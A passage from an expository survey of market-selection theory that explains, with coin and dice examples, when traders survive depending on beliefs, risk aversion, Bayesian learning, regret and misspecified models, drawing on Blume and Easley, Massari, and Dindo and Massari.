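| 10 | 3.7 | 21% |

Risk-averse traders dislike large differences in consumption across histories, so they bet less on their disagreements and lose less when they are wrong. At γ = 10, Ben still has a fifth of the total after 100 tosses, but his share tends to zero. The rule also accounts for Carl's growth rate. The price he traded at had a relative entropy of 0.0056 and his γ was 1/3, so his share grew at three times that value.

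*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* prints the factor as 1/(1−γ) in an example about coin bets, but the formulas for stakes and savings in the same example give 1/γ. The printed factor would imply that accurate traders vanish whenever γ is above one, which contradicts the rest of the paper.

How quickly a vanishing trader declines depends on their risk aversion, γ. Massari (2017), in *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs*, uses a fair coin to show that this can change the order among the losers. One trader puts heads at 0.6 and has log utility (γ = 1), and another puts it at 0.7 and has γ = 5. With only these two in the market, the trader at 0.7 vanishes. If a third trader joins with the correct belief and the same discount factor, both of the others vanish, but the one at 0.6 loses about 2.0% of their consumption per toss and the one at 0.7 about 1.7%. The ratio of the worse forecaster's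 wealth to the better one's therefore grows without limit, although both of their shares tend to zero.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

With two traders, the ratio of their discounted probabilities determines who vanishes. With more, it is harder to say exactly who survives, and some published conditions establish less than they seem to. A trader must have the highest survival index to survive, but *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that this isn't always sufficient, because traders can tie for the highest index and some of them may still vanish.

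Suppose four traders bet on a fair four-sided die. Each favours a different side, giving it a probability of 0.4 and the other sides 0.2 each, and all four have a discount factor of 0.98. A fifth trader, Erin, knows that every side has a probability of 0.25, but her discount factor is about 0.932, just low enough to make her survival index equal to theirs. Let d be the number of times a trader's favourite side has come up beyond the expected quarter of the rolls. The discounted probability that this trader gives to the history is then 2^d times Erin's. If one side is ten rolls ahead of expectation, the discounted probability for the trader who favours it is about a thousand times Erin's.

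Erin therefore has a substantial share only when all four sides have come up almost exactly as often as expected. For a given number of rolls, three of the counts determine the fourth, so the counts follow a random walk in three dimensions. A random walk in one or two dimensions keeps returning to its starting point, but in three dimensions it eventually leaves for good. So Erin vanishes, even though she ties for the highest index and is the only one with correct beliefs. With a three-sided die and similar opponents, she would keep recovering and so survive in the weaker sense.

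For traders with fixed beliefs about independent draws, this can happen only if their discount factors differ. If their discount factors are the same, traders who tie must be equally inaccurate, and Blume and Easley show that each of them will then repeatedly come to hold nearly everything.

Another problem is that Theorem 8 in the 2006 paper on complete and incomplete markets is false. The theorem gives a sufficient condition for a trader to vanish, and it allows for traders who learn. The condition adds up the relative entropy of each trader's forecasts in each period, given what has happened so far. Among equally patient traders, the theorem implies that a trader vanishes if their total exceeds another's by an amount that grows without limit. Massari (2013) gave a counterexample in *Comment on If You're so Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?*

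Massari describes a market in which this fails, even though it sounds almost like the definition of forecasting worse. Traders bet on repeated tosses of a fair coin. Xavier always gives heads a probability of one-third, and Yvonne always gives it two-thirds. A third trader copies whichever of them has the better record so far, and says one-half when they are tied. All three have log utility and the same discount factor. The copier's forecast is never less accurate than Xavier's or Yvonne's, and it is exactly right at every tie. Since ties keep happening forever, the gap in total relative entropy grows without limit, and by Theorem 8 Xavier and Yvonne should both vanish.

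The copier vanishes. At a tie, it gives the next result a probability of one-half, while the trader who then takes the lead gave it two-thirds. The copier's probability for the whole history therefore falls by a quarter relative to the leader's. Between ties the copier makes the same forecasts as the leader, so it never catches up. A hundred tosses produce about eight ties on average, counting the start, and eight ties leave the copier with a tenth of the leader's probability. The copier's correct forecasts at ties don't help it, because it is always competing with whichever of the other two traders has just been lucky.

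No single rival beats the copier permanently. While Yvonne leads by a wide margin, the copier can be far ahead of Xavier, and later Xavier and Yvonne may swap places. So a trader vanishes if an equally patient rival is more accurate, but can also vanish without such a rival. Sandroni's test compares errors averaged over time, and all three traders tie on it, so it doesn't show which of them vanishes.

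Massari's 2017 paper shows that a trader vanishes if and only if their discounted probability β_i^t p_i(h), divided by the largest discounted probability of any trader at that date, tends to zero. Erin vanishes by this test. The trader with the largest discounted probability can change from one date to the next, so the copier can lose to Xavier and Yvonne together without losing to either alone.

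The proof starts from the optimality condition. If q(h) is the price of consumption in history h, then λ_i β_i^t p_i(h) = q(h)/u_i′(c_i(h)) for every trader. Adding this up over all traders gives

Σ_i λ_i β_i^t p_i(h) = q(h) × Σ_i 1/u_i′(c_i(h)).

The last sum stays between two positive numbers, because nobody can consume more than the total endowment and somebody must consume a sizable share of it. The price therefore stays within fixed multiples of the sum of discounted probabilities, whatever the traders' risk attitudes. If a trader's discounted probability becomes negligible relative to that sum, the trader's marginal utility must go to infinity, so their consumption goes to zero.

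The error in Theorem 8 doesn't affect the survival index or the examples that rely on it. Massari notes that the theorem's condition can give a wrong answer only when the gap between two traders' log-probabilities grows more slowly than the number of periods. With fixed beliefs and independent draws, the gap grows this slowly only between equally accurate traders. Such slow growth is common among traders who learn, since their forecasts may all approach the truth.

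## Which learning traders survive?

Many traders who start with inaccurate forecasts vanish even though they eventually learn the true probabilities. A trader's wealth depends on the probability they gave to the whole history, including the early part when they were still learning. Their errors may shrink toward zero and still add up to an unlimited loss. A trader survives only if this accumulated loss stays within a fixed distance of the best competitor's.

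Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.7. Nora knows this, but Felix starts by treating every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely and updates by Bayes' rule. After t tosses with h heads, he assigns a probability of (h + 1)/(t + 2) to heads on the next toss, which tends to 0.7. They start with equal wealth and bet in proportion to their beliefs.

After t tosses, Felix's forecast is typically off by about √(0.21/t). A forecast that is off by a small amount δ has a relative entropy of about δ²/0.42, so the next toss lowers the natural log of his wealth relative to Nora's by about 1/(2t) on average. This loss tends to zero, but its sum over T tosses grows like ½ ln T, without limit. If exactly 70% of the tosses land heads, Nora has about 9 times as much as Felix after 100 tosses, 87 times as much after 10,000 and 870 times as much after a million. His forecast is typically within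 about 0.0005 of the truth by then, but his wealth is still falling relative to Nora's on average.

### The price of each parameter

Felix has one number to learn. In their 2008 survey, Blume and Easley give the cost for a trader who has d numbers to learn and spreads a smooth prior over all their possible values. If the true model θ is among those the trader considers, then after a history h of t rounds

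ln(p_θ(h)/p_i(h)) ≈ (d/2) ln(t/2π) + ½ ln det J(θ) − ln g(θ).

Here p_θ(h) is the true probability of the history and p_i(h) is the probability the trader gave it. J(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data distinguish θ from nearby models, and g(θ) is the density of the trader's prior at the truth. The formula leaves out a random term that doesn't grow with t. For Felix, after 100 tosses with 70 heads, the formula gives 2.16 nats, and the exact figure is 2.17.

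Only the first term grows with t. A trader gains a fixed amount from a prior that favoured the right region, but loses another ½ ln t for each extra parameter to learn. So if two equally patient Bayesians both allow for the truth, the one with more parameters vanishes. Blume and Easley's 2001 working paper already had this result, describing selection among Bayesians by the size of their parameter space.

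For example, suppose someone tosses two independent coins each round, each with a 0.7 chance of heads. One trader assumes that the coins are independent and have the same chance of heads, so she has only one parameter to estimate. A second trader lets the two chances differ, and a third also allows for a link between the coins. All three learn the truth, but relative to the first trader's wealth, the second's shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√T and the third's in proportion to 1/T, where T is the number of rounds.

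The first trader wins only because the simplifying assumption happens to be true. If the coins' chances differed even slightly, that trader would settle on a wrong forecast and lose a fixed amount per round on average, so the total loss would eventually exceed any multiple of ln T. A small difference in patience would also eventually outweigh the disadvantage of extra parameters, because its effect also grows by a fixed amount each round.

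The effect vanishes when averaged over time, because (ln t)/t tends to zero, so Sandroni's test cannot distinguish these traders. The error Massari found in Theorem 8 doesn't affect the result, because the formula uses the probability of the history that actually occurred.

### Regret

Computer scientists often study learning without assuming that the outcomes follow any fixed probabilities. They judge a learner by *regret*, the extra log wealth that the best fixed investment rule, picked in hindsight, would have earned:

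R(T) = max_a Σ_t ln a(s_t) − Σ_t ln a_t(s_t).

In this formula, s_t is the state in round t, a_t(s) is the share of wealth the trader staked on state s in that round, and a(s) is the share that a fixed rule stakes on s in every round.

Easley and colleagues connect regret to market selection in the revised version of their 2025 paper. In a market like Ann and Ben's, prices cancel from the ratio of two traders' wealth, and so does the best rule in hindsight, which is the same for everyone. This leaves

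ln(w_A(T)/w_B(T)) = R_B(T) − R_A(T) + ln(w_A(0)/w_B(0)).

The equation holds exactly at every date and for every sequence of outcomes. If Ann and Ben started with equal wealth and their regrets are now 3 and 5 nats, Ann has e² (about 7.4) times Ben's wealth.

It follows that a trader vanishes if their regret exceeds some rival's by an amount that grows without limit. A trader survives, in the stronger sense, if and only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a constant. Even a constant factor matters, so a trader with a regret of ln T vanishes against one with a regret of ½ ln T, although a computer scientist would class both as O(log T).

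A *no-regret* learner has regret that grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so its average regret per round tends to zero. Simple methods based on gradient descent guarantee regret of order √T, and more elaborate methods that exploit the shape of the logarithm reduce this to order ln T. These guarantees hold even if an adversary chooses the outcomes. Researchers usually regard a no-regret learner as successful, but it can still lose everything in a market, because relative wealth depends on total regret.

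Felix is a no-regret learner as well as a Bayesian. Easley and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over all possible distributions makes the same investments as exponential weights, a standard no-regret algorithm. Felix's regret after T tosses is largest, at ln(T + 1), if every toss lands the same way. It then grows about twice as fast as it does with a coin whose chance of heads stays at 0.7.

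A trader can also survive without learning anything about the coin. Massari studies a trader who adopts the market's own prices as beliefs. If everyone has log utility and the same discount factor, this trader bets a fraction of their wealth on each state equal to that state's price, so their share of total wealth never changes.

These results depend on wealth compounding. Easley and colleagues note that in many auctions and retail markets a firm earns a separate profit each period, so a slow learner may earn less than its rivals without being driven out. But if last period's profit sets this period's budget, the slow learner's disadvantage may still compound.

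### Why a short list of models beats an open mind

Even Nora has some regret. If 75 of 100 tosses land heads, a trader who had staked 75% on heads throughout would have beaten her by about 0.6 nats, although she couldn't have known to bet that number. Easley and colleagues work out her expected regret by comparing her with a "magic agent" who stakes the states' eventual frequencies from the first round. Her regret after T rounds is T times the relative entropy between those frequencies and the true chances. The frequencies typically differ from the true chances by an amount proportional to 1/√T, so the relative entropy shrinks like 1/T and her expected regret approaches a constant. With S states, that constant is about (S − 1)/2 nats, which is half a nat for a coin and two and a half for a six-sided die. Nobody who lacks information about future outcomes can expect to do better in the long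 run.

Now suppose Hilda thinks the chance of heads is 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8, and gives each a prior probability of one-third. Betting by Bayes' rule has the same effect as dividing her money among three funds, each of which bets one model's probabilities forever. One of the funds does exactly what Nora does. Hilda therefore always has at least a third of what Nora would have from the same start, whatever happens, and her regret never exceeds Nora's by more than ln 3, or 1.1 nats. In general, a Bayesian with a finite list of models trails a trader who knows the truth by at most ln(1/λ), where λ is the prior probability of the true model. (Nora's regret on an actual sequence does occasionally climb, about as fast as ln ln T, but only the difference between her regret and Hilda's affects their shares.)

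Felix has no such fund, because he spread his money over a continuum of models and put none on exactly 0.7. After T tosses, the models that have done about as well as 0.7 lie in a band whose width is proportional to 1/√T. The fraction of his money that started in that band is also proportional to 1/√T, and its logarithm gives the ½ ln T that he loses.

So a learner with logarithmic regret, which is about the best that methods without a list of models can guarantee, still sees its share of wealth shrink toward zero against a Bayesian whose finite list contains the truth. Felix's wealth relative to Hilda's falls slowly, by a factor of about ten each time the number of tosses rises a hundredfold, whereas the relative wealth of a trader with linear regret falls exponentially.

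Easley and colleagues ran simulations in which one of two states had a true chance of 0.7. In one simulation, a Bayesian drove a no-regret learner out of the market when both considered the same three models, which put that chance at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. The no-regret learner used UCB (upper confidence bound), an algorithm that picks one model each round, favouring those with good records and those it has seldom tried.

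In another simulation, one Bayesian considered the same three models and a second also considered 0.5. Both survived because both lists included the true model. The first started with a third of their money on that model and the second with a quarter, so by the fund argument, their wealth should settle at a ratio of four to three. When Easley and colleagues replaced both Bayesians with UCB learners, the shorter list helped only at the start. UCB keeps experimenting, and in the long run the two learners' shares were comparable.

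### When the truth is not on the list

Hilda's advantage depends on the true chance being exactly one of her three numbers. If a Bayesian trader's list of models omits the true one, the posterior probability settles on the model with the lowest relative entropy to the truth. From then on, the trader's regret grows by a fixed amount per round on average, so they vanish against any no-regret learner, however small the model's error.

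Easley and colleagues also simulated this case, over a million rounds. The true chance was again 0.7. The Bayesian considered 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, and a UCB learner considered 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3. They started with equal wealth. In the first 10,000 rounds the Bayesian held at least half the wealth about half the time, because it settled on 0.8 quickly while UCB was still experimenting. In the second half of the simulation UCB held almost all the wealth almost all the time. The test favored UCB, because only UCB considered the true chance. The theorem also covers no-regret learners that start without a list of candidates.

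The Bayesian could have done better with the models it had. Giving 0.8 a weight of 80% and 0.3 a weight of 20% yields a forecast of exactly 0.7. But Bayes' rule moves all the weight to the single best model, 0.8, which is less accurate than the 0.7 forecast by 0.028 nats a round. Massari (2025), in *Under-reaction*, finds that a learner who responds too weakly to evidence can ruin a Bayesian if some mixture of the models is more accurate than any one of them and the under-reaction is strong enough. With the same information, the under-reacting learner never loses everything to the Bayesian. This doesn't make under-reaction the best rule in general. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani, in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, compared four ways of learning in two cases where the models were wrong, and found them hard to rank by long-run performance.

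A Bayesian with a slightly wrong list can stay rich for a long time. Let ε be the total variation distance between the truth and the best model on the list, which for a coin is just the error in the chance of heads. The relative entropy is then at least 2ε². Easley and colleagues define the survival time τ as the time for which the trader can expect to hold more than half the wealth against one rival. For a rival whose regret grows as f(t), it solves

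f(τ) = 2ε²τ + R,

where R is the expected regret of someone who knows the truth. The table gives the resulting upper bounds, along with worked figures for a trader who is certain that the chance is 0.71 when it is 0.7.

| Rival's regret | Survival time is at most of order | Trader certain of 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (Hilda) | 1/ε² | up to 4,600 tosses |
| Logarithmic (Felix) | 1/ε³ | about 18,000 tosses |
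| √T | 1/ε⁴ | about 17 million tosses |

The middle bound is loose. Solving the equation directly gives a time that grows like (1/ε²) ln(1/ε), which is why 18,000 is far below 1/ε³, or a million. A confident and nearly correct trader has a real but temporary advantage over a learner like Felix, while its advantage over a rival with a regret of √T may last longer than any market does. However, √T and ln T are worst-case limits for many algorithms, and Easley and colleagues leave open how much regret such learners typically have in a market.

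A Bayesian can also fail with the truth on the list, if the updating itself is noisy. Take two models, one of them correct. The log-odds between them should rise or fall by the evidence from each toss. Easley and colleagues suppose that the learner instead computes

new log-odds = (1 + η_t) × evidence from this toss + (1 − η_t) × old log-odds,

where η_t is either +η or −η with equal chances. The learner gives the right weight to old and new evidence on average. But a 1% increase and a 1% decrease multiply to 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, so over many tosses the influence of old evidence almost certainly fades to nothing. The learner's beliefs never converge, and Easley and colleagues conclude that regret is linear for any positive η. Any learner whose regret grows more slowly would then eventually drive this one out.

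They present this as a sign that Bayesian learning is fragile, but they don't say how fast the regret rises, and the rise can be extremely slow. With η at 1%, old evidence typically takes about 14,000 tosses to lose half its influence. If two models put the probability of heads at 0.7 and 0.6, and the first is true, it gains about 300 nats of log-likelihood on the second in that time. The wrong model's weight is therefore almost always negligible, and the noisy learner would look perfect for longer than anyone could watch. Leaving out the true model is the more serious problem in practice, because even an error of 0.01 in the probability matters within thousands of rounds.

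### Two repairs

So far the true chances have stayed fixed. If they change, a Bayesian can suffer linear regret even when its list of models includes every distribution that occurs. In an example from Easley and colleagues, heads has a chance of 3/4 for the first two-thirds of the rounds and 1/4 for the rest, and the learner considers just these two models. If there are 3,000 rounds, the log-odds favour the first model by about 1,100 nats after the first 2,000. Each later toss removes about 0.55 nats on average, so the learner would need about 2,000 more rounds to abandon the old model, but only 1,000 remain. Easley and colleagues prove that over T rounds, the learner's expected regret relative to someone who knew about the change in advance exceeds T/23.

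The first repair keeps every model's weight from falling too low. After the ordinary Bayesian update in round t, the learner adds t⁻² to every model's weight and rescales the weights to sum to one. In the example, the second model's weight would then be at least about one in four million after 2,000 rounds. The learner could make up that deficit in about 28 rounds.

The addition shrinks over time because a constant floor would leave some money on wrong models in every round, which makes regret linear. The sum of t⁻² over all rounds is finite, so the total loss from the addition stays bounded, and the floor falls slowly enough that recovery takes a time proportional only to ln t. If the true distribution never changes, this learner has constant regret with high probability, so it does about as well as an ordinary Bayesian. If there are n periods with different distributions, its regret is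 of order n ln T, compared with a trader who knows all the dates and distributions in advance. That trader would still drive it out if the distribution kept changing. The repair also works only if every distribution is on the list, so it wouldn't help the Bayesian who settled on 0.8.

The second repair is for that Bayesian. The learner bets by Bayes' rule while running a no-regret algorithm on paper, and keeps track of how much more log wealth the algorithm would have earned. If this gap reaches a threshold, the learner switches to the no-regret algorithm for good. The threshold has to be high enough that bad luck rarely triggers it when the list is right. Easley and colleagues set it at

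b_t = L √(2t ln(π²t²/(6δλ_min))),

where L is the most that one round can add to the gap, λ_min is the smallest prior probability on the list and δ is the chance of a false switch that the learner will tolerate. They set δ to 1/T.

If the truth is on the list, the learner then has a probability of at least 1 − 1/T of never switching, and its expected regret exceeds the ordinary Bayesian's by at most L. For any sequence of outcomes, its regret exceeds the no-regret algorithm's by at most b_T + L, which is of order √T up to a logarithmic factor.

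That second guarantee is much weaker in a market than it sounds, because a trader with regret of order √T is ruined when trading against anyone with logarithmic regret. For example, with three equally likely models, a million rounds and at least 10% of wealth on each state, the formula implies that the simulated Bayesian that settled on 0.8 would switch only after about 560,000 rounds, when it was already more than 15,000 nats behind. It would then match the no-regret algorithm in every round, but a rival who had used that algorithm from the start would already hold practically all the wealth.

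## What happens when no trader's model is right?

A Bayesian trader whose set of models omits the true one loses to a no-regret learner, but a market may not contain such a learner. Suppose every trader has a fixed, wrong belief and all are equally patient. If one belief is strictly closest to the truth in relative entropy, the trader who holds it ends up with all the wealth, and prices stay wrong. If two beliefs are tied for closest, the traders who hold them keep overtaking each other in wealth forever. If the true probabilities change, a different belief can become the closest, and wealth may take a long time to shift to the trader who holds it.

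### One belief is closest

Suppose an event has a true chance of 0.1 in every round. Ivy estimates it at 0.02 and Jack at 0.2. Ivy's estimate is closer, but her relative entropy is 0.084 and Jack's is 0.037, because the event happens five times as often as she expects. If they start with equal wealth and bet in proportion to their beliefs, a ticket on the event initially costs 0.11, close to the true chance. Jack's wealth then grows relative to Ivy's by an average of 0.048 nats a round, and the price tends to 0.2. As in Ann and Ben's market, the price ends up less accurate than it started, with a relative entropy about 70 times as high.

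Blume and Easley show that if total consumption is constant and one trader has a higher survival index than all the others, prices converge to that trader's belief. The prices then stay wrong, because Jack never revises his belief and nobody in the market has a better one.

Statisticians already knew a version of this result. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when a Bayesian's set of models doesn't include the true one, the posterior probability concentrates on an "asymptotic carrier", the set of models closest to the truth in relative entropy. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) notes that Berk's proof needed independent observations and rather strong restrictions on the models. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*,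 proved a similar result for models with infinitely many parameters and gave conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

Wealth moves between log traders by Bayes' rule, so Berk's result also applies to them, with each trader's beliefs as a model and starting wealth as the prior. If a single model is closest to the truth, the posterior settles on it. If several are tied for closest, the posterior may never settle, as in an example Berk gave.

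### Two beliefs tie

Olive puts the chance of heads at 0.6, Piet puts it at 0.4 and the coin is fair. Each has a relative entropy of 0.020. Every head multiplies Olive's wealth relative to Piet's by 1.5 and every tail divides it by 1.5, so if they start level the ratio is always

1.5^(heads − tails).

The logarithm of the wealth ratio is a random walk with no drift, so it keeps returning to zero and eventually moves arbitrarily far in both directions. When there have been ten more heads than tails, Olive has 98% of the wealth and the price is 0.597; when there have been ten more tails than heads, she has less than 2% and the price is 0.403. Both will happen infinitely often, as will far more lopsided splits.

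Both traders therefore survive in the weaker sense but not in the stronger one. Blume and Easley call a survivor *negligible* if the fraction of time they spend above any given positive share tends to zero. Olive and Piet are not negligible, but Erin would be in the version of her market with a three-sided die, because her recoveries become rarer and rarer.

The price is exactly right whenever there have been equal numbers of heads and tails, but this also becomes rare, with a probability of about 8% after 100 tosses and 0.8% after 10,000. Most of the time the price is close to 0.4 or 0.6, so it is about as bad a forecast as either trader's.

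For this coin, the price can be wrong even on average over time. Blume and Easley suspected in their 2006 draft that this could happen, but they had no proof. By the arcsine law, a standard result on random walks, long leads are more likely than an even division of time. In about 41% of long runs, one of the two traders is ahead at least nine-tenths of the time, which puts the average price above 0.58 or below 0.42. The average never settles, however long they trade. The same law contradicts a theorem in the draft, by which the fraction of time that each such trader spends holding nearly all the wealth settles at a positive number. Blume and Easley had marked the draft "very incomplete", and their 2008 survey leaves the theorem out.

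With fixed beliefs, an exact tie is a coincidence. If the true chance of heads were 0.501, Olive would eventually take everything. But a near-tie can look like a tie for a very long time. Here, her expected total gain would match one standard deviation of luck only after about 250,000 tosses.

### Three or more tied traders

Blume and Easley use geometry to explain why, among any number of equally patient traders who tie, each trader repeatedly comes to hold nearly all the wealth. The traders' beliefs all lie on one curve (or surface) of equal relative entropy from the truth. Because it bulges outward, no trader's belief is a weighted average of the others'. Each trader therefore has some range of lucky results that favours them over all the rest, and the random walk goes far into that range infinitely often.

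The price moves around within the range of the tied traders' beliefs, which need not include the truth. Their errors can cancel out only if they err in opposite directions. For example, suppose three traders bet on a fair three-sided die, and their probabilities for the sides are (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5, 0.2). They tie because each uses the same three numbers in a different order. But all three give the third side a probability between 0.2 and 0.3, so its price stays in that range forever, although its true chance is one-third.

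Even then, the price may stop coming close to the truth. Erin's four opponents each favour a different side of a fair four-sided die. If they trade without her, their beliefs average to a quarter for every side, so all four prices are close to right only when the traders have roughly equal wealth. That requires the four sides to have come up almost the same number of times. Eventually this stops happening, for the same reason that Erin vanished, and the four prices are never all close to correct again.

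### When the true chances change

A trader who has fallen far behind may become the better forecaster. Suppose the coin has a 0.7 chance of heads for the first 1,000 tosses and a 0.45 chance after that. Olive's 0.6 is closer at first, and Piet's 0.4 is closer later. After 1,000 tosses there are about 400 more heads than tails, and Olive has about 10^70 times Piet's wealth. From then on, tails outnumber heads by an average of one every ten tosses, so Piet needs about 4,000 more tosses to catch up.

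For almost all of that time, the price stays near 0.6, even though 0.4 is now the better forecast. Once the counts are nearly level, the price falls from about 0.59 to 0.41 in about 140 tosses on average. Someone watching only the price might conclude that the coin had just changed, when it had changed thousands of tosses earlier.

The delay follows from Blume and Easley's equation for the log wealth ratio, which adds up all results and gives old ones as much weight as new ones. The delay therefore equals the old model's lead in log wealth divided by the rate at which the new model gains on it. It is especially long if the old model won by a lot and the new one is only slightly better.

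The bound from Beygelzimer and colleagues allows this because it only limits the price's total log loss over the whole history, here to at most ln 2 more than Piet's. The price's log loss was about 162 nats lower than Piet's over the first 1,000 tosses, so it can be about 162 nats higher over later tosses without breaking the bound. A learner can shorten such a delay by keeping a minimum weight on every model, but a market has no such minimum unless new traders with the neglected view keep arriving with money.

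If conditions keep changing back and forth, who survives depends on the long-run average. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.7 during three-fifths of the tosses and 0.3 during the rest. Heads then come up 54% of the time, so Olive ends up with all the wealth and the price stays near 0.6 in both phases, although Piet forecasts better in two-fifths of the rounds. If the phases are long, both would lose to a trader who puts heads at 0.6 after a head and at 0.4 after a tail, because that trader's model, though also wrong, responds to the changes.

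### How selection loses information

Suppose the coin is fair again, Piet still puts heads at 0.4, and Olive now puts it at 0.7. Piet's relative entropy is 0.020 and Olive's is 0.087, so his share of the wealth tends to 1 and the price tends to 0.4. Yet if Piet had two-thirds of the wealth and Olive one-third, the price would be exactly 0.5, the true probability, because her error would offset his.

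In general, relative entropy is convex, which means that an average of forecasts never scores worse than the average of their scores:

I_q(Σ_i w_i p_i) ≤ Σ_i w_i I_q(p_i).

The average forecast can also be more accurate than the best single forecast, as it is here. The idea that markets benefit from this is called the "wisdom of the crowd", which Dindo and Massari trace to Francis Galton in 1907. They point out that markets benefit only if wealth is divided among traders so that their errors cancel, and that the literature gives little reason to expect this. Selection makes such a division harder to sustain, because it moves wealth to the trader who is less wrong until no one is left to offset that trader's bias. Blume and Easley likewise conclude that markets select among beliefs instead of balancing them.

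### Traders who lean toward the consensus

Dindo and Massari found a way for selection to preserve the balance. Each trader i in their model has a fixed private view v_i but doesn't fully trust it. The trader's actual belief is

p_i = (1 − α_i) × consensus + α_i × v_i,

where α_i is the weight on the private view. A trader with α = 1 ignores everyone else. Under log utility and constant total consumption, the consensus is the market price, and this rule gives the same portfolio as betting a fraction of the Kelly amount.

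Suppose Piet and Olive both use α = 0.2. If Piet had nearly all the wealth, the price would be about 0.4. Piet would believe 0.4, but Olive would believe 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.46, which is closer to the truth, so she would gain on him. If Olive had nearly all the wealth, the price would be about 0.7 and Piet would believe 0.64, so he would gain on her. A trader who gets rich moves the price toward their own bias, which leaves the poorer trader with the better forecast, so neither can take over. Wealth keeps returning toward a division at which they forecast equally well. At that division the price is 0.4875, Piet believes 0.47 and Olive believes 0.53.

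Olive survives only if she leans far enough toward the consensus that her belief would be more accurate than Piet's when he sets the price, which here requires α below two-thirds. With α = 0.9, she would believe 0.67 at a price of 0.4, and she would vanish. The price becomes more accurate only if Piet leans too. If he ignores the consensus while Olive uses α = 0.2, and both have log utility, both survive, but the price is no more accurate on average than Piet's 0.4. This follows from another of Dindo and Massari's results, that over the long run no trader forecasts better than the wealth-weighted consensus and every survivor forecasts exactly as well as it does.

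If both Piet and Olive lean, the price becomes more accurate than either one's private view. Dindo and Massari prove that if some weighted average of the leaning traders' private views equals the truth, the average relative entropy of the consensus tends to zero as those traders' α tends to zero. Dindo and Massari simulated Piet and Olive's market for the four values of α below. The figures are approximations calculated from the model.

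| α for both traders | Price centres on | Typical distance from 0.5 | Average relative entropy | Tosses to halve an early error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.100 | 0.020 | never |
| 0.2 | 0.488 | 0.047 | 0.0044 | 43 |
| 0.05 | 0.497 | 0.023 | 0.0010 | 170 |
| 0.001 | 0.500 | 0.003 | 0.00002 | 8,700 |

The last column shows the drawback of relying heavily on the consensus. Traders who do so disagree very little, so little wealth changes hands and a bad initial price takes a long time to improve. If everyone set α to zero, no private views would be left to determine a price.

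With log utility and the same α for everyone, it is easy to see how this changes the movement of wealth. The price π(s) is then the wealth-weighted average of the private views. A trader's wealth is still multiplied by p_i(s)/π(s) when state s occurs, and substituting the rule for p_i gives

w_i′ = (1 − α) w_i + α × w_i v_i(s)/π(s).

The last fraction is the share that Bayes' rule would assign if everyone bet on their private view, so each toss moves wealth only a fraction α of the way toward that share. A learner who under-reacts to evidence revises the weights on a list of models in the same way. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) studies such learners using the expected gap between the Bayesian posterior and the current weights. This gap is zero when the weighted forecast equals the truth, so a learner who takes small steps can stay near a good mixture, while full Bayesian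 updating keeps overshooting it.

Leaning doesn't require traders to care whether the price is accurate. In the log case, Dindo and Massari show that it never makes a trader's forecasts worse in the long run, and that it improves them if the price keeps differing from the trader's private view. But the price cannot be more accurate than the best private view if all the private views err in the same direction, or if one trader's view is already correct, in which case that trader ends up with all the wealth. The model assumes that each trader keeps the same α forever. Opposed beliefs can also persist for other reasons, such as traders staking little enough on them.

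Risk attitudes matter here, even though they don't affect who survives when beliefs are independent of prices. Dindo and Massari compare the price with a consensus that weights each trader's belief by one divided by their marginal utility. With log utility and constant total consumption, the price and the consensus are equally accurate. If beliefs stay diverse, the price is more accurate than the consensus when risk aversion, γ, is above one for all survivors, and less accurate when it is below one for all of them. Higher risk aversion slows the shift of wealth, which keeps opposed beliefs closer to balance. With γ = 2, for example, the price is more accurate than Piet's forecast even if he ignores the consensus, as long as Olive gives it enough weight.

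With γ below one, early luck can decide the outcome. Dindo and Massari simulate this in their 2019 working paper, setting γ at 0.5 and adding two traders with more extreme private views, 0.2 and 0.8. Piet and Olive use α = 0.05, and the extreme traders use α = 0.2. In one run, Piet and Olive take over and the price ends up more accurate than Piet's private view. In another run with the same settings, the extreme traders gain an early lead and make the price inaccurate. Because Piet and Olive base nearly all of their beliefs on that price, they become less accurate than the extreme traders and vanish.

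## When do traders with poor forecasts survive?

The market rewards what traders do with their money, and beliefs matter only because they guide it. In a complete market, a trader chooses what fraction δ of their wealth to save each period and what share a_s of those savings to stake on each state s. Apart from terms that are the same for everyone, the log of their wealth then changes by an average of

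ln δ − I_q(a)

per period, where q is the true distribution. In the theorem of Sandroni and of Blume and Easley, the effects of risk aversion on saving and on stakes offset each other. If one of the theorem's assumptions fails, a poor forecaster may save enough, or bet well enough by accident, to survive. The market may also give better forecasters no way to bet against them.

### Fixed saving rates

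Suppose habit or law fixes everyone's saving at the same rate, so that only stakes matter. A trader with beliefs p and risk aversion γ who looks one period ahead stakes

a_s ∝ p_s^(1/γ) × π_s^(1 − 1/γ),

where π_s is the price of state s as a share of the price of a full set of tickets. Unless γ is 1, the trader invests as a log trader with distorted beliefs would. Carl, for example, knows that heads has a chance of 0.7, but at Lena's prices his wealth changes as if he were a log trader who believed 0.79.

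A mistaken forecast can therefore help a trader. Oscar is as bold as Carl (γ = 1/3) but puts the probability of heads at only 0.667. At Lena's prices, where heads costs 65% of a full set, his boldness and his error cancel, so he stakes 70% on heads. He gains on both Carl, who has the right belief, and Lena, who has the right attitude to risk. Blume and Easley similarly conclude from their 1992 theorem that traders who maximise expected utility can lose to others whose rules no rational trader would choose.

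The winner can also depend on who starts out rich. If Carl held nearly all the wealth, heads would cost 70% of a full set, he would stake exactly 70% on it, and Lena's wealth would shrink relative to his. With fixed saving, whoever gets far enough ahead tends to win, so the outcome depends on starting wealth and early luck.

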